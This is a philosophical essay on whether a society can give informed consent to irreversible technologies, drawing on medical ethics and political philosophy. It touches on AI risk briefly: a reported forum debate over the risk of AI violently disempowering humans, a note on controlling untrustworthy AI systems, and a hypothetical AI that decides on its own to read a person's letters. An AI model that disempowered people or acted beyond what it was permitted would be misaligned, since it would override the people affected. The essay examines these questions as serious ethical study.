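Some rights already belong to groups in this way. Lupin and Townsend, in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech*, describe Indigenous peoples' right under a United Nations declaration to have a say in decisions that affect them. Communities hold this right collectively and exercise it "through their own representative institutions". A member who disagrees with those institutions would first have to win the argument within the community.

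The collective interpretation focuses on what the group does for its members, who can sometimes protect an interest only by acting together. P2P Foundation's *Collective Consent* gives an example from Anouk Ruhaak, in which patients with a certain cancer are deciding whether to share their data with researchers. If half of them do, outsiders can fairly easily infer information about the other half, and if the cancer is genetic, the data may expose relatives too. A patient who refuses alone therefore gains little. A group refusal would give this patient real protection, but the group may decide to share the data instead.

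The participatory interpretation requires a procedure that involves the affected group at various stages. This comes closest to what Hansson wants. Dissenters can object while the design can still change, and may end up with a project they dislike less. But people can participate fully without consenting to the outcome, for example by arguing against a power station at every public meeting.

### Tacit consent

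Political philosophers have considered the problem of outvoted citizens for centuries, because almost every law has opponents. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that each must personally agree to join a political community. Once they have joined, the majority has "a right to act and conclude the rest", where "conclude" means bind. Locke reasoned that a single body can move in only one direction and must go where the greater force carries it. On this view, dissenters have agreed to the procedure and so, indirectly, to its results.

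Hardly anyone alive has joined a state in this way, so the argument needs tacit consent. *Consenting Adults*, a Justice Harvard lecture guide, summarizes Locke's view that people who choose to live in a society tacitly agree to obey the tax laws that a majority passes. David Hume objected in 1748 that many people have no such choice. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't simply move abroad. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. The objection is even stronger for a global transformation, because even people with the money and language skills to move abroad couldn't escape it.

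Locke also writes that any number of people may form a community because this doesn't injure the freedom of the others, who "are left as they were". That may be true of people who stay outside a new commonwealth, but people who stay out of a decision to release a self-spreading gene are not left as they were.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually frown on patients giving a doctor *carte blanche* to do whatever seems appropriate. A citizen who accepted every future decision of the majority would be giving the same kind of consent. The encyclopedia adds that people may be unable to sign away certain rights at all, such as the right not to be in a clinical trial that they cannot leave. An irreversible transformation resembles such a trial. Tacit consent can be real consent where refusing is easy, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections, but continuing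 to live somewhere is too weak a sign of agreement to authorize something permanent.

### Hypothetical consent

Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant connected respect for persons with treating them in ways they could rationally consent to, whether or not they actually had. John Rawls later asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. On this approach, an outvoted citizen has no complaint if they would have agreed when thinking impartially.

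Even people who think impartially may disagree about risk. Suppose a technology would enrich nine people in ten and ruin the tenth, and nobody knows who will be ruined. Rawls thought that people choosing without knowing their position should compare options by their worst outcomes, which would lead them to refuse. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should go by their average prospects, so they would accept if the gains were large enough. Hansson sees no single rule that everyone would adopt. If a theorist assumes that everyone uses the same rule, that rule determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing.

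Hypothetical agreement is not consent, even if it is unanimous. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and a surgeon can't operate on a patient who is capable of deciding and objects, just because a rational person would have agreed. But the fact that people would have agreed to a policy can still be a good reason for a government that already has authority to adopt it.

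Hansson proposes a way to justify imposing risks on people without their consent. Each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but others may override it within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. For example, you and I put up with the risk from each other's cars, and each of us lives near a factory whose products the other uses. The system has to be equitable because a society could otherwise leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

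This seems right for cars and factories, where people exchange many small risks and the exchanges can roughly balance. It is harder to apply to a single enormous change, because someone harmed by it may never get anything in return.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, bases the authority of democratic law on equality rather than on actual or imagined agreement. Citizens disagree about how to arrange their common life, and everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience. In Christiano's view, giving each person an equal say is how a society can still publicly treat its members as equals. A citizen who defies a democratic law because they think they know better is putting their own judgment above everyone else's, so the law has authority over them even if they voted against it.

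This better explains why the outvoted citizen should put up with the power station, and it doesn't assume that the citizen agreed. Someone can have a duty to accept a decision without having given permission for it, so perhaps a government sometimes needs only authority, unlike a surgeon, who needs permission.

Christiano holds, though, that a majority loses its authority by taking away other citizens' equal say or basic liberties, and he also worries about minorities who lose nearly every vote. Irreversible decisions raise a related problem. Opponents of a power station may still persuade the next majority to close it, but opponents of a self-spreading gene lose for good. A supermajority rule would leave fewer people in this position, but they would still not have consented.

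### Whether anyone consented to agriculture

Some people think the idea of a society's consent is confused. Matthew Barnett (2024) proposed in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that advanced AI systems should have legal rights. In June 2025, Barnett argued in the comments with Ryan Greenblatt, who advocates methods for keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.

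Greenblatt wrote that a substantial risk of AI violently disempowering humans could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in return for the benefits, but doubted that they currently did. Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals but becomes "less coherent" for a whole society. Barnett asks whether society consented to the emergence of agriculture or to the industrial revolution, and considers collective consent in such cases neither meaningful nor practically achievable. Barnett prefers to weigh costs and benefits, and thinks that for people now alive, the benefits of faster progress significantly outweigh the risk of violent disempowerment. Elsewhere on the forum, Barnett suggests that farming would have felt like an existential risk to a tribe of hunter-gatherers because it threatened everything that mattered to them. If they had been able to veto it, the world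 would presumably have lost everything that farming later made possible.

The history is good evidence that enormous changes can happen without consent, but it doesn't show that consent to them would be meaningless. It makes sense to say that nobody consented to industrialization. Farming spread over thousands of years through countless separate choices, so there was never a proposal to accept or reject. But a company or government about to release a particular technology could propose it first and wait for an answer.

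Weighing harms against benefits also has problems. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so a simple calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks that a rational person could refuse to expose one individual to such a high risk. People often defend these calculations by saying that luck evens out over many decisions, but Hansson notes that no later good luck could make up for a nuclear war.

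Barnett could answer that nearly everyone alive stands to gain from AI, so the calculation doesn't depend on sacrificing anyone in particular. That might make going ahead a good decision, but it wouldn't mean that everyone had consented, just as a doctor who correctly predicts that an operation will help a patient still needs the patient's agreement.

Greenblatt then suggested a test in which 100 randomly chosen literate English speakers would have several months to read and to question experts. They would then say how much risk of violent disempowerment is worth taking for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide is good at all. Greenblatt asked whether Barnett would reconsider if they strongly disagreed with him.

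Barnett doubted it, even if the panel called for a pause, because people think about large policy questions differently from how they think about their own lives. The panel's answer therefore wouldn't reveal much about what its members want for themselves. Barnett also thought that several months was too short, and that we rightly trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policies. Barnett guessed that the panel would largely defer to experts and recommend continuing at about the current rate, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation.

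The point about people's own lives is the stronger of the two. Patients have special authority over their own bodies, and no panel member has similar authority over the public. The argument from expertise is less convincing, because patients may overrule doctors who know the odds far better. Whether the odds are worth taking depends on what the patient cares about. Asveld adds that with new technologies, estimating the odds is hard to separate from judging whether they are worth taking, since experts' estimates already rest on debatable assumptions. That gives laypeople a reason not to take the estimates on trust, but it also makes it harder to treat laypeople's verdict as purely a judgment about values.

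If Greenblatt's panel rejected Barnett's view, that would be some evidence of what informed people would choose, and much better evidence than a philosopher's guess about hypothetical consent. But the hundred members could give permission only for themselves unless everyone else had authorized them to do more, and a split of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence about the population they came from.

### Who belongs to the group

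Greenblatt limited the panel to English speakers for simplicity. Any real procedure would also have to exclude some people, and some of them might have a great deal at stake. From 1975 Sweden ran a nuclear power station at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. A serious accident could have endangered the city, but Danes had no vote in Sweden. They protested for years, and their government pressed for closure. Sweden shut down the last reactor in 2005.

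The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that giving a say to everyone a decision affects is circular, because we can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who takes part. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone on Earth a vote on everything. A narrower rule would include only people who have to obey the decision. Swedish law doesn't bind Danes, so this rule would have excluded them from a vote on Barsebäck, and it would exclude the neighbours of a country that releases a self-spreading gene. A vote can't settle who should be included, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

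Christiano's argument for an equal say works best among people whose interests are so entangled that they have roughly equal stakes in the same arrangements. Fellow citizens usually meet this condition, but Christiano doubts that humanity as a whole does. A single technology could still give people in many countries an equal stake in one decision, even if they share little else. A national majority would then lack the authority over foreigners that it has over its own dissenters. Future people would also have a stake in the decision, but nobody can ask for their consent.

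Even a unanimous national vote would not solve this. If every citizen of one country agreed to release the gene, that might be consent to its spread within their borders, but they could not consent for people in neighboring countries, where it could also spread.

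## What a society would have to understand

Even if someone could ask everyone whom an irreversible technology might affect, they would still have to explain what people were agreeing to. Doctors do this partly with a consent form, but new technologies usually come without one. Green (2023) notes in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that bystanders who could be hit by a self-driving car are not asked to sign a form. Trying to write one is useful because some lines are much harder to fill in than others.

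### The consent form

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018) describes a hypothetical patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer. His oncologist invites him to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine. The consent form covers the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits, and his other treatment options. People in drug trials can normally withdraw whenever they like.

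The table outlines what such a form might contain and what anyone could write today about two other proposals. One is to release a self-spreading gene into mosquitoes that carry malaria. The other is to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| | Vaccine trial | Self-spreading gene | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether the vaccine is safe | To reduce malaria | Many purposes, some of them disputed |
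| Procedure | A schedule of injections and tests | Releases at named sites, then uncontrolled spread | Blank after the first few systems |
| Known risks, with rates | Side effects, with rates from animals or earlier patients | Some named harms, few rates | Some named harms, no rates |
| Benefits | A low chance of helping Miguel | Fewer deaths, by a rough estimate | Large hopes, no rates |
| Alternatives | Other treatments, or none | Bed nets, drugs and vaccines | AI for single tasks, or slower development |
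| Right to withdraw | At any time | Blank | Blank once society depends on it |

The consent form for the gene has fewer gaps than the one for AI, so how much a society can know in advance depends a lot on the technology. The withdrawal line is blank on both forms almost by definition, since a society that could easily withdraw would not be facing an irreversible change. Withdrawal has limits in medicine too, since Miguel can refuse his next injection but can't undo one he has already had.

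The lack of known rates is nearly as serious. Researchers can report that a drug gave three patients in a hundred a fever because they gave it to patients and counted. There are no earlier transformations by AI to count. People publish probabilities that such a transformation will end badly, and some have thought hard about their estimates, but these are judgments, not observed frequencies. Anyone who listed them beside the fever rate on a consent form would have to explain the difference.

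### Three kinds of ignorance

A society may lack information it needs to give consent because experts know it and the public doesn't, because nobody knows it yet, or because nobody could describe the outcome in advance. These problems have different remedies, if they have any.

The public can learn what experts already know only through education, including honest disclosure. For example, a biologist can explain that a self-spreading gene passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half. But longer documents don't necessarily educate anyone. According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, consent forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. There is also less settled knowledge to teach about AI, because experts disagree about basic questions.

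Citizens can't be taught facts that nobody has discovered. Even if they learned everything biologists know about the gene, they still wouldn't know whether it will spread to a related species. Only research can answer that, and some effects may appear only in the wild. Researchers can test the gene in caged mosquitoes, but those tests can't show what would happen to the birds that feed on mosquitoes. Finding that out would require releasing the gene, which is the step that needs permission.

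*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* contrasts outcomes that nobody can describe with the ordinary uncertainty of medicine. A patient choosing between two treatments doesn't know how either will turn out, but the doctor can list the possible outcomes, with their severity and likelihood, and the patient can roughly work out how much each would matter. A patient who can't grasp what an outcome would be like can't work out how much it would matter, even with an accurate probability.

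A society may lack even the words to describe the changes it would be consenting to. In 1700 an English farmer could have understood that engines would one day pump water out of mines. A traffic jam, unemployment benefit or the weekend would have been much harder to explain, because they belong to a way of life that did not exist yet. No research of the time would have produced a good description. A warning that life would become very different in ways nobody could foresee would have been true and fair, but it would have given the farmer little to weigh.

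### Systems that change after the agreement

Some AI systems may change how they work after people have agreed to use them. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), a philosophy article, calls this problem "radical ignorance". People who accept the terms of service cannot know what the system will later become, so they cannot give informed consent to it. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* adds that people may be unable to meaningfully withdraw their consent, and that saying yes may undermine their future choices.

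The article on radical ignorance allows that consent could still be valid, because people are just as ignorant in some other situations where their consent seems perfectly good. Its explanation, called the institutional approach, is that certain institutions protect people's autonomy well enough to make consent valid even when it is not fully informed.

The protection might resemble that in drug trials. An ethics committee reviews the trial before it starts, and a monitoring board may be able to stop it if too many patients fall ill. Researchers may also have to tell participants about new findings that could make them want to leave. Miguel can reasonably sign without knowing what will happen, partly because other people will be monitoring the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* similarly holds that patients can consent to the use of self-learning medical software if they are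 assured that the doctor will keep control of the final decision. People also need an alternative. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* calls consent "de facto meaningless" if a government introduces AI into policing or welfare and keeps no system without it.

A regulator could do for a society roughly what the monitoring board does for Miguel, as long as it can still act on bad news. An irreversible step removes the power to stop or leave, which are probably the most important protections. Others would remain, such as independent review beforehand and a compensation fund. But a technology that transforms a society may also transform its courts and regulators, so nobody could promise that these protections would last. The institutional approach therefore supports consenting to a supervised trial much more strongly than consenting to a permanent change.

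### How little a person has to understand

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could long control an AI system much smarter than they are. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), Yampolskiy calls developing such systems an unethical experiment on eight billion people. They have not consented to it, and Yampolskiy thinks they can't, "because nobody understands what they are consenting to".

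Millum and Bromwich ask for much less understanding than this. By valid consent they mean consent that succeeds in waiving a right, and they argue that a person has to understand only three things to give it:

- that they are giving consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what they are consenting to

They define the last item narrowly. The doctor and the patient must have the same understanding of what the consent allows the doctor to do that would otherwise violate the patient's rights. In one of their examples, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm. He imagines the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor is going to take a muscle sample with a much bigger one, and he would have refused if he had known. If he took her to mean medical needles in general, his consent covers the big needle, however much it surprises him. But if he thought she meant only the thin kind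 when she meant the big one, he and the doctor have failed to communicate, and he has not consented to anything.

Unknown risks don't invalidate consent on this account. Suppose the vaccine has dangers that no scientist suspects, and the oncologist tells Miguel that there may be some. Millum and Bromwich argue that his consent is valid, because otherwise nobody could validly consent to anything. Now suppose the oncologist knows about one of these dangers and hides it. Miguel understands as much as before, but his consent is now invalid. They conclude that the difference can't lie in what he understands, and that the oncologist has taken control of his decision by withholding the information.

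If they are right, Yampolskiy reaches his conclusion too quickly. Nobody can predict the results of Miguel's trial either, so in one sense nobody understands what they are consenting to there. Consent would instead fail if there were no shared idea of what the developers may do. This could easily happen with AI, because people who said yes to "AI" while picturing a chatbot have not agreed to a system that commands an army.

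An AI system that makes its own decisions also raises a problem that a vaccine does not. A side effect is a consequence of an injection that Miguel allowed. If a machine later decides to read his letters, that looks more like a separate act that would need its own permission. The developers could ask people to permit whatever the system may do, but then it would be very unclear which rights people were giving up.

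Societies have a more immediate problem with the first two items on the list. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot or votes in a general election thinks they are consenting to a transformation of society, and nobody has told them how to refuse. So Yampolskiy is right that people have not consented. But a clear proposal and a recognized way to refuse would fix this problem, so it doesn't show that consent is impossible.

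Miguel's oncologist carefully explained the vaccine's risks to him, but a week after agreeing to take part, when he has had his first injection, he says he is sure it is safe because she is a doctor. The minimal account awkwardly implies that his consent could still be valid. By the same reasoning, a public could validly accept a technology that most people wrongly thought was harmless, provided the developers had disclosed the dangers. Millum and Bromwich accept that informed consent also has other purposes, such as protecting people's interests and helping them decide well, and that these may require more understanding than waiving a right does. A society that cared about making a good decision, and not only about whether the developers had permission, would want people to understand more than the minimal account requires.

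Millum and Bromwich also explain why the validity of consent matters even when the other person acted in good faith. If an owner mishears a request and gives away a lawn blower, they have grounds to ask for it back. A society that discovered after an irreversible change that its consent had been invalid could not return to its old way of life.

### Choices that change the chooser

Someone who understands all the available facts may still be unable to tell whether a choice is good for them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues for this in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of a 2014 book. In her example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives, because you know only one. Your friends' enthusiasm isn't much help either, because they now have the preferences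 of vampires.

Paul thinks that some real decisions are similar, such as whether to have a first child, or whether someone born deaf should get an implant that lets them hear. These experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning you can learn what they are like only by having them. They can also be personally transformative, meaning they change what you care about most. Tasting a durian, a pungent fruit, is usually only epistemically transformative.

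In the usual theory of rational choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. If you don't know what it is like to be a vampire, you have no value to put into the sum. If becoming one would change what you care about, you could value it by what you care about now or by what you would care about afterwards, and it isn't obvious which is right. Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover who you will become.

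Many philosophers think the problem is less serious than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe. It seems rational to look, even though you don't know what you will see. Paul answers that you would then be relying on how other people valued the experience, whereas people naturally want to base big personal decisions on what the experience would be like for them.

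A choice may be hard to evaluate but still possible to consent to. Millum and Bromwich point out that an adult who has never had sex can validly consent to it without knowing what it will feel like. Daniel Villiger has similarly argued that irreducible ignorance need not invalidate a patient's consent to a transformative treatment. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss his position in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*.

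### A society whose values will change

Paul's argument about not knowing what an experience is like seems weaker for public decisions. Paul accepts that when the stakes are moral, people can often choose without considering what the experience would be like. Citizens can judge a technology by how many lives it would save, or by whether people would still be free to criticize the government, without imagining how they would feel. They may have nobody to consult about these effects, though. A country can ask a neighbour that already uses a technology, but humanity has no neighbour that AI has already transformed.

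Changing values are a bigger problem, because new people will gradually replace the ones who made the decision. Suppose today's citizens would rate life without a technology 7 out of 10 and life with it 4, while people who grew up with it would rate their lives 8. The choice then depends on whose values count. For an individual, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. A society could try the same, giving today's values a weight of *w* and later values a weight of 1 − *w*. Adopting the technology then scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*. Not adopting it scores 7, assuming values would otherwise stay the same. Adoption is therefore better only if today's values get less than a quarter of the weight.

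The sum doesn't determine what the weight should be. It also assumes that 7 points mean the same to both generations, and such comparisons are hard even within one person's life.

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats your future selves as if they were other people. This objection has little force for a society, because most of its future members will be other people. But that also means today's citizens would be deciding what other people will value, without being able to ask them. Those people may later approve, but they might also have approved of the opposite decision if they had grown up with its results. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find a similar problem in law. Lawmakers may want to know whether a policy makes people better off by their own judgment, but for transformative choices this test may not give a unique answer, because people might be happy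 either way. So even if a developer is right that our grandchildren will be grateful for a technology, their gratitude would be weak evidence that we should agree to it.

Changing values don't seem enough by themselves to make consent impossible. People from 1900 would dislike a good deal about the present, and if this made their decisions meaningless, no society could plan more than a generation ahead. But irreversible policies, unlike most, prevent later citizens from changing course if they disagree. Today's citizens can also have views about how values should change. They might accept nearly anything their grandchildren came to believe through open argument, but object to the same beliefs if a company had designed a product to produce them.

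Sometimes there may be no single choice to evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a long relationship. Neither the first coffee nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but decades later the two people may have become very different. A technology can transform a society in the same gradual way. If developers asked for consent to each small step, people might reasonably agree every time and never consider where the steps were leading.

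### Technology as a social experiment

Yampolskiy calls AI development an experiment in order to condemn it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who also worked on consent to nanomaterials, makes a more practical use of the idea. When people have little experience of using a technology, they can't reliably assess its benefits and dangers beforehand, so introducing it amounts to an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), van de Poel proposes that such experiments should meet conditions adapted from medical ethics. There are sixteen of them, including these:

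- There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.
- The people in charge monitor the results, contain the risks, expand gradually, and are able and willing to stop.
- They avoid locking society in.
- The people exposed have information about the experiment, can influence how it runs, and can withdraw.
- Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
- The experiment shares out hazards and benefits fairly, and someone reverses any harm or, if that is impossible, compensates for it.

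This makes permission ongoing rather than a one-time decision, and lets people fill in some of the missing information as they go. A few hospitals could use an AI system for two years and publish its mistakes, and other hospitals could then decide based on actual error rates.

A small trial can miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. The first few cars gave people little idea of what suburbs would be like. Trials can also change the people who take part. In *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, Manor (2023) distinguishes two benefits of letting communities try different political arrangements. Others can observe the results, and the participants may come to see things differently, which makes the society's perspectives more diverse. With a transformative technology, this change in the participants could make the results harder to interpret.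 If everyone in a trial town grew fond of the technology, researchers would not know whether it served them well or had changed what they wanted. Keeping some towns without it would help researchers compare outcomes and would let people with the older values give their opinion.

An irreversible technology can't meet all of van de Poel's conditions, because at some point nobody will be able to stop it or withdraw from it. Compensation is a poor substitute if the harm reaches almost everyone. The framework is most useful while people can still run trials and end them. They could put off asking for permanent permission until they knew much more. But they would have to notice when the next step was the permanent one, which may be hard if dependence grows slowly. A hospital that stops training its staff to work without an AI system may have made the system very difficult to remove, even if its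 use is still officially a trial.

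## How high the standard should be when a decision cannot be undone

Even if people notice that the next step is permanent, they will not know everything about it, so someone has to decide how much understanding and confidence are enough. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs little of either. Most doctors would expect more from a patient who wants to come off a ventilator, and it seems natural to expect a great deal from a society about to change itself for good. It is harder to say exactly what should rise with the stakes, and why.

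### More ability for more dangerous decisions

The risk-sensitive threshold is the rule that a more dangerous decision requires greater ability from the person making it. Buchanan and Brock defend it in *Deciding for Others* by arguing that assessing capacity is already a compromise between a patient's freedom and welfare. If doctors cared only about freedom, they would follow any choice a patient managed to express. They assess capacity because they also care about the patient's welfare. When a choice puts more welfare at risk, Buchanan and Brock think the compromise should give more weight to protecting the patient.

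The Court of Appeal's *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992) brought a similar rule into English law. Miss T was about twenty, heavily pregnant and ill with pneumonia after a road accident. She was in pain and taking a narcotic drug. After time alone with her mother, a fervent Jehovah's Witness, she told the staff she didn't want a blood transfusion. They assured her she probably wouldn't need one, and a doctor misleadingly suggested that other fluids would do. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn and she became critically ill. Her father and boyfriend went to a judge, who allowed the hospital to give her blood, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

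Lord Donaldson used the case to advise doctors about refusals in general. He wrote, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required," and told them to resolve any doubt about a refusal in favour of preserving life. The quoted sentence raises the ability a patient needs, while the advice about doubt raises only the evidence doctors need before they follow a refusal.

*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, reports that several psychiatrists still set a higher standard for capacity when the stakes are high. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports that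 legal systems also fairly consistently set stricter conditions for interventions with longer-lasting consequences.

### Accepting without being able to refuse

Suppose a treatment is safe and a patient will die without it. Refusing it by mistake would kill her, while accepting it by mistake would do her little harm. A risk-sensitive threshold therefore requires more ability to refuse than to accept, and Buchanan and Brock conclude that she may be capable of accepting the treatment but incapable of refusing it. Many critics find this incoherent, because a person who can only say yes doesn't seem to have a choice.

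Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that take a side on that question. In 22 of them, patients need greater decision-making ability when the risk is higher. In another 12, the required ability stays the same, but assessors need stronger evidence of it before a patient makes a dangerous choice. The other 7 accept neither idea. The count is a rough guide to expert opinion because some people wrote several of the publications. Mark Wicclair, for example, wrote three of the 12.

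Supporters mostly say that the rule fits how people already judge capacity and that it balances freedom against welfare. Critics mostly worry about paternalism. They argue that if a doctor may raise the standard until a patient fails, a promise never to overrule capable patients would not protect patients. Supporters answer that the danger of a decision only determines how high the standard is, and that patients can still meet it.

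The dispute is partly about what capacity is. Nine publications treat it as depending only on a person's internal abilities, and all nine reject the risk-sensitive threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. Of the 17 publications that let outside circumstances count towards capacity, 16 accept the threshold.

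Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, argues that the test of capacity should be stricter for refusing a treatment than for accepting it, even if both decisions require the same ability. Nobody can measure that ability perfectly or knows exactly how much is enough, so a lenient test will pass some patients who lack capacity and a strict one will fail some who have it. Passing an incapable patient who accepts a treatment usually does little harm, because doctors mostly offer beneficial treatments, but passing one who refuses may deprive them of something they need.

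This argument assumes that doctors have a duty to offer only what they think will benefit the patient, and that they are fairly good at judging what will. A company that wants to release an irreversible technology may have no such duty to the public, and it profits if the public agrees. If the public agrees by mistake, the outcome is therefore less likely to be good anyway than when a patient does. A society can also usually accept later a technology it refuses now, but it can't undo its acceptance of an irreversible one. So the reasoning that supports a higher standard for refusing treatment may support a higher standard for accepting an irreversible technology.

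### Complexity instead of severity

Severity may only seem to matter because grave decisions tend to be complicated, as five of the publications in Berens and Kim's review argue. The idea is attractive because a more complicated decision takes more ability to understand, and an assessor can say so without judging whether the patient is about to choose badly.

But even some opponents of the risk-sensitive threshold reject this proposal, because a dangerous decision can be simple. A patient on a ventilator may face a choice that is easy to understand but has one fatal option, while someone comparing two insurance plans may be baffled even though the choice hardly matters. The same is true in politics. Tax reform is complicated, but the next parliament can amend it. A proposal to release a self-spreading gene may fit on one page, even though the release may be irreversible. If the standard depended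 on complexity, voters would have to meet a higher one for the tax reform than for the gene release.

Complexity still matters because it affects how much help people need before they can decide. Clear explanations and more time can make a decision easier to understand without making it less dangerous.

### The case against thresholds

Govert den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, agrees with the critics that nobody can have the authority to accept a treatment without the authority to refuse it. Having authority over a choice means that one's decision stands whichever way it goes. If a patient isn't able enough to refuse, her acceptance doesn't count either, and the doctor needs a representative's consent. But the bar for the whole choice may still rise when one option is dangerous. A patient might have the authority to choose among three treatments, but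 not among those three and a fourth that is far worse.

Den Hartogh's larger objection is to treating capacity as a test that patients pass or fail. He asks what a patient with "sufficient" ability has enough ability for. If self-rule were all that mattered, anyone who could tell the options apart and pick one would pass. People who ask for more than this are already weighing something else, such as the patient's welfare or whether the choice fits the values she has lived by. Den Hartogh would rather doctors did this weighing openly. A doctor would set out how able the patient is, how dangerous her choice is, how much it matters to her sense of who she is, and how invasive it would be to overrule her, instead of declaring that she lacks capacity.

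Den Hartogh accepts that there is a serious argument for a simpler test, at least in law. People often misjudge what is good for someone else, and a doctor who is allowed to consider everything can find a reason to overrule almost anyone. But hiding those reasons inside a finding of incapacity doesn't remove them. An official who says the public is incapable of deciding about a technology might mean that people don't understand it, or that they would probably give the wrong answer. Den Hartogh's approach would require the official to say which.

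### How sure a society should be

Once the stakes are in the open, some simple arithmetic shows how they affect the standard. Suppose that going ahead brings a gain *B* if it is the right decision and a loss *L* if it is the wrong one, and that staying put brings neither. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead is right. The expected gain is then *pB* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

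*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, the standard is a probability of 0.9. If people could reverse a mistake in time to limit the loss to 1, the standard would be 0.5, and any better-than-even chance would be enough. On this account, irreversibility raises the standard because it increases the loss from a mistake.

The formula also sets different standards for accepting and refusing, though people's abilities are the same in both cases. With a bar of 0.9, they need to be very confident to accept the technology, but should refuse it if they think there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will be harmful. Similarly, if losing her place at chef school is twenty times as bad for the cooking student as a good omelette is good, her bar is 20/21, or about 0.95. She should make something else that day, although she cooks as well as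 ever.

This bar applies to a decision, whereas a capacity test applies to the person making it, but the two are connected if more able people are more often right. The three numbers in the formula have to be estimated separately, and for an irreversible transformation all of them are open to dispute. The formula also treats a 10 percent chance of losing 9 as being as bad as a certain loss of 0.9, so someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophe would set the bar higher.

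### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that comparing expected gains and losses like this can make permanent decisions, such as building on a natural area, look too attractive. If people may later learn more about what a valley is worth, flooding it now removes the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued that this lost chance should count against flooding the valley, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

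Suppose a technology will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 12 with probability 0.4. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or +1.2, and the probability of a gain is above the break-even level of 12/22, or about 0.55. But suppose people could learn which outcome to expect by waiting five years, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. They would then go ahead only if they expected a gain, which would now be 9, and otherwise they would lose nothing. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0, or 5.4, more than four times that of going ahead now.

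Waiting is so valuable here only because people learn something and are free to act on it. If they learned nothing in five years and went ahead anyway, they would get 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 12, or 0.6, half of what they would have got by starting at once. If a government has promised the developer a licence regardless of the research results, the five years are wasted. Waiting also doesn't help with facts that may emerge only after release, as with the self-spreading gene.

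### What delay costs

In the example, waiting does little harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delaying AI far more capable than humans would do significant harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that such a system could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. People who die during a delay cannot be brought back, so on this view waiting is irreversible too. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation.

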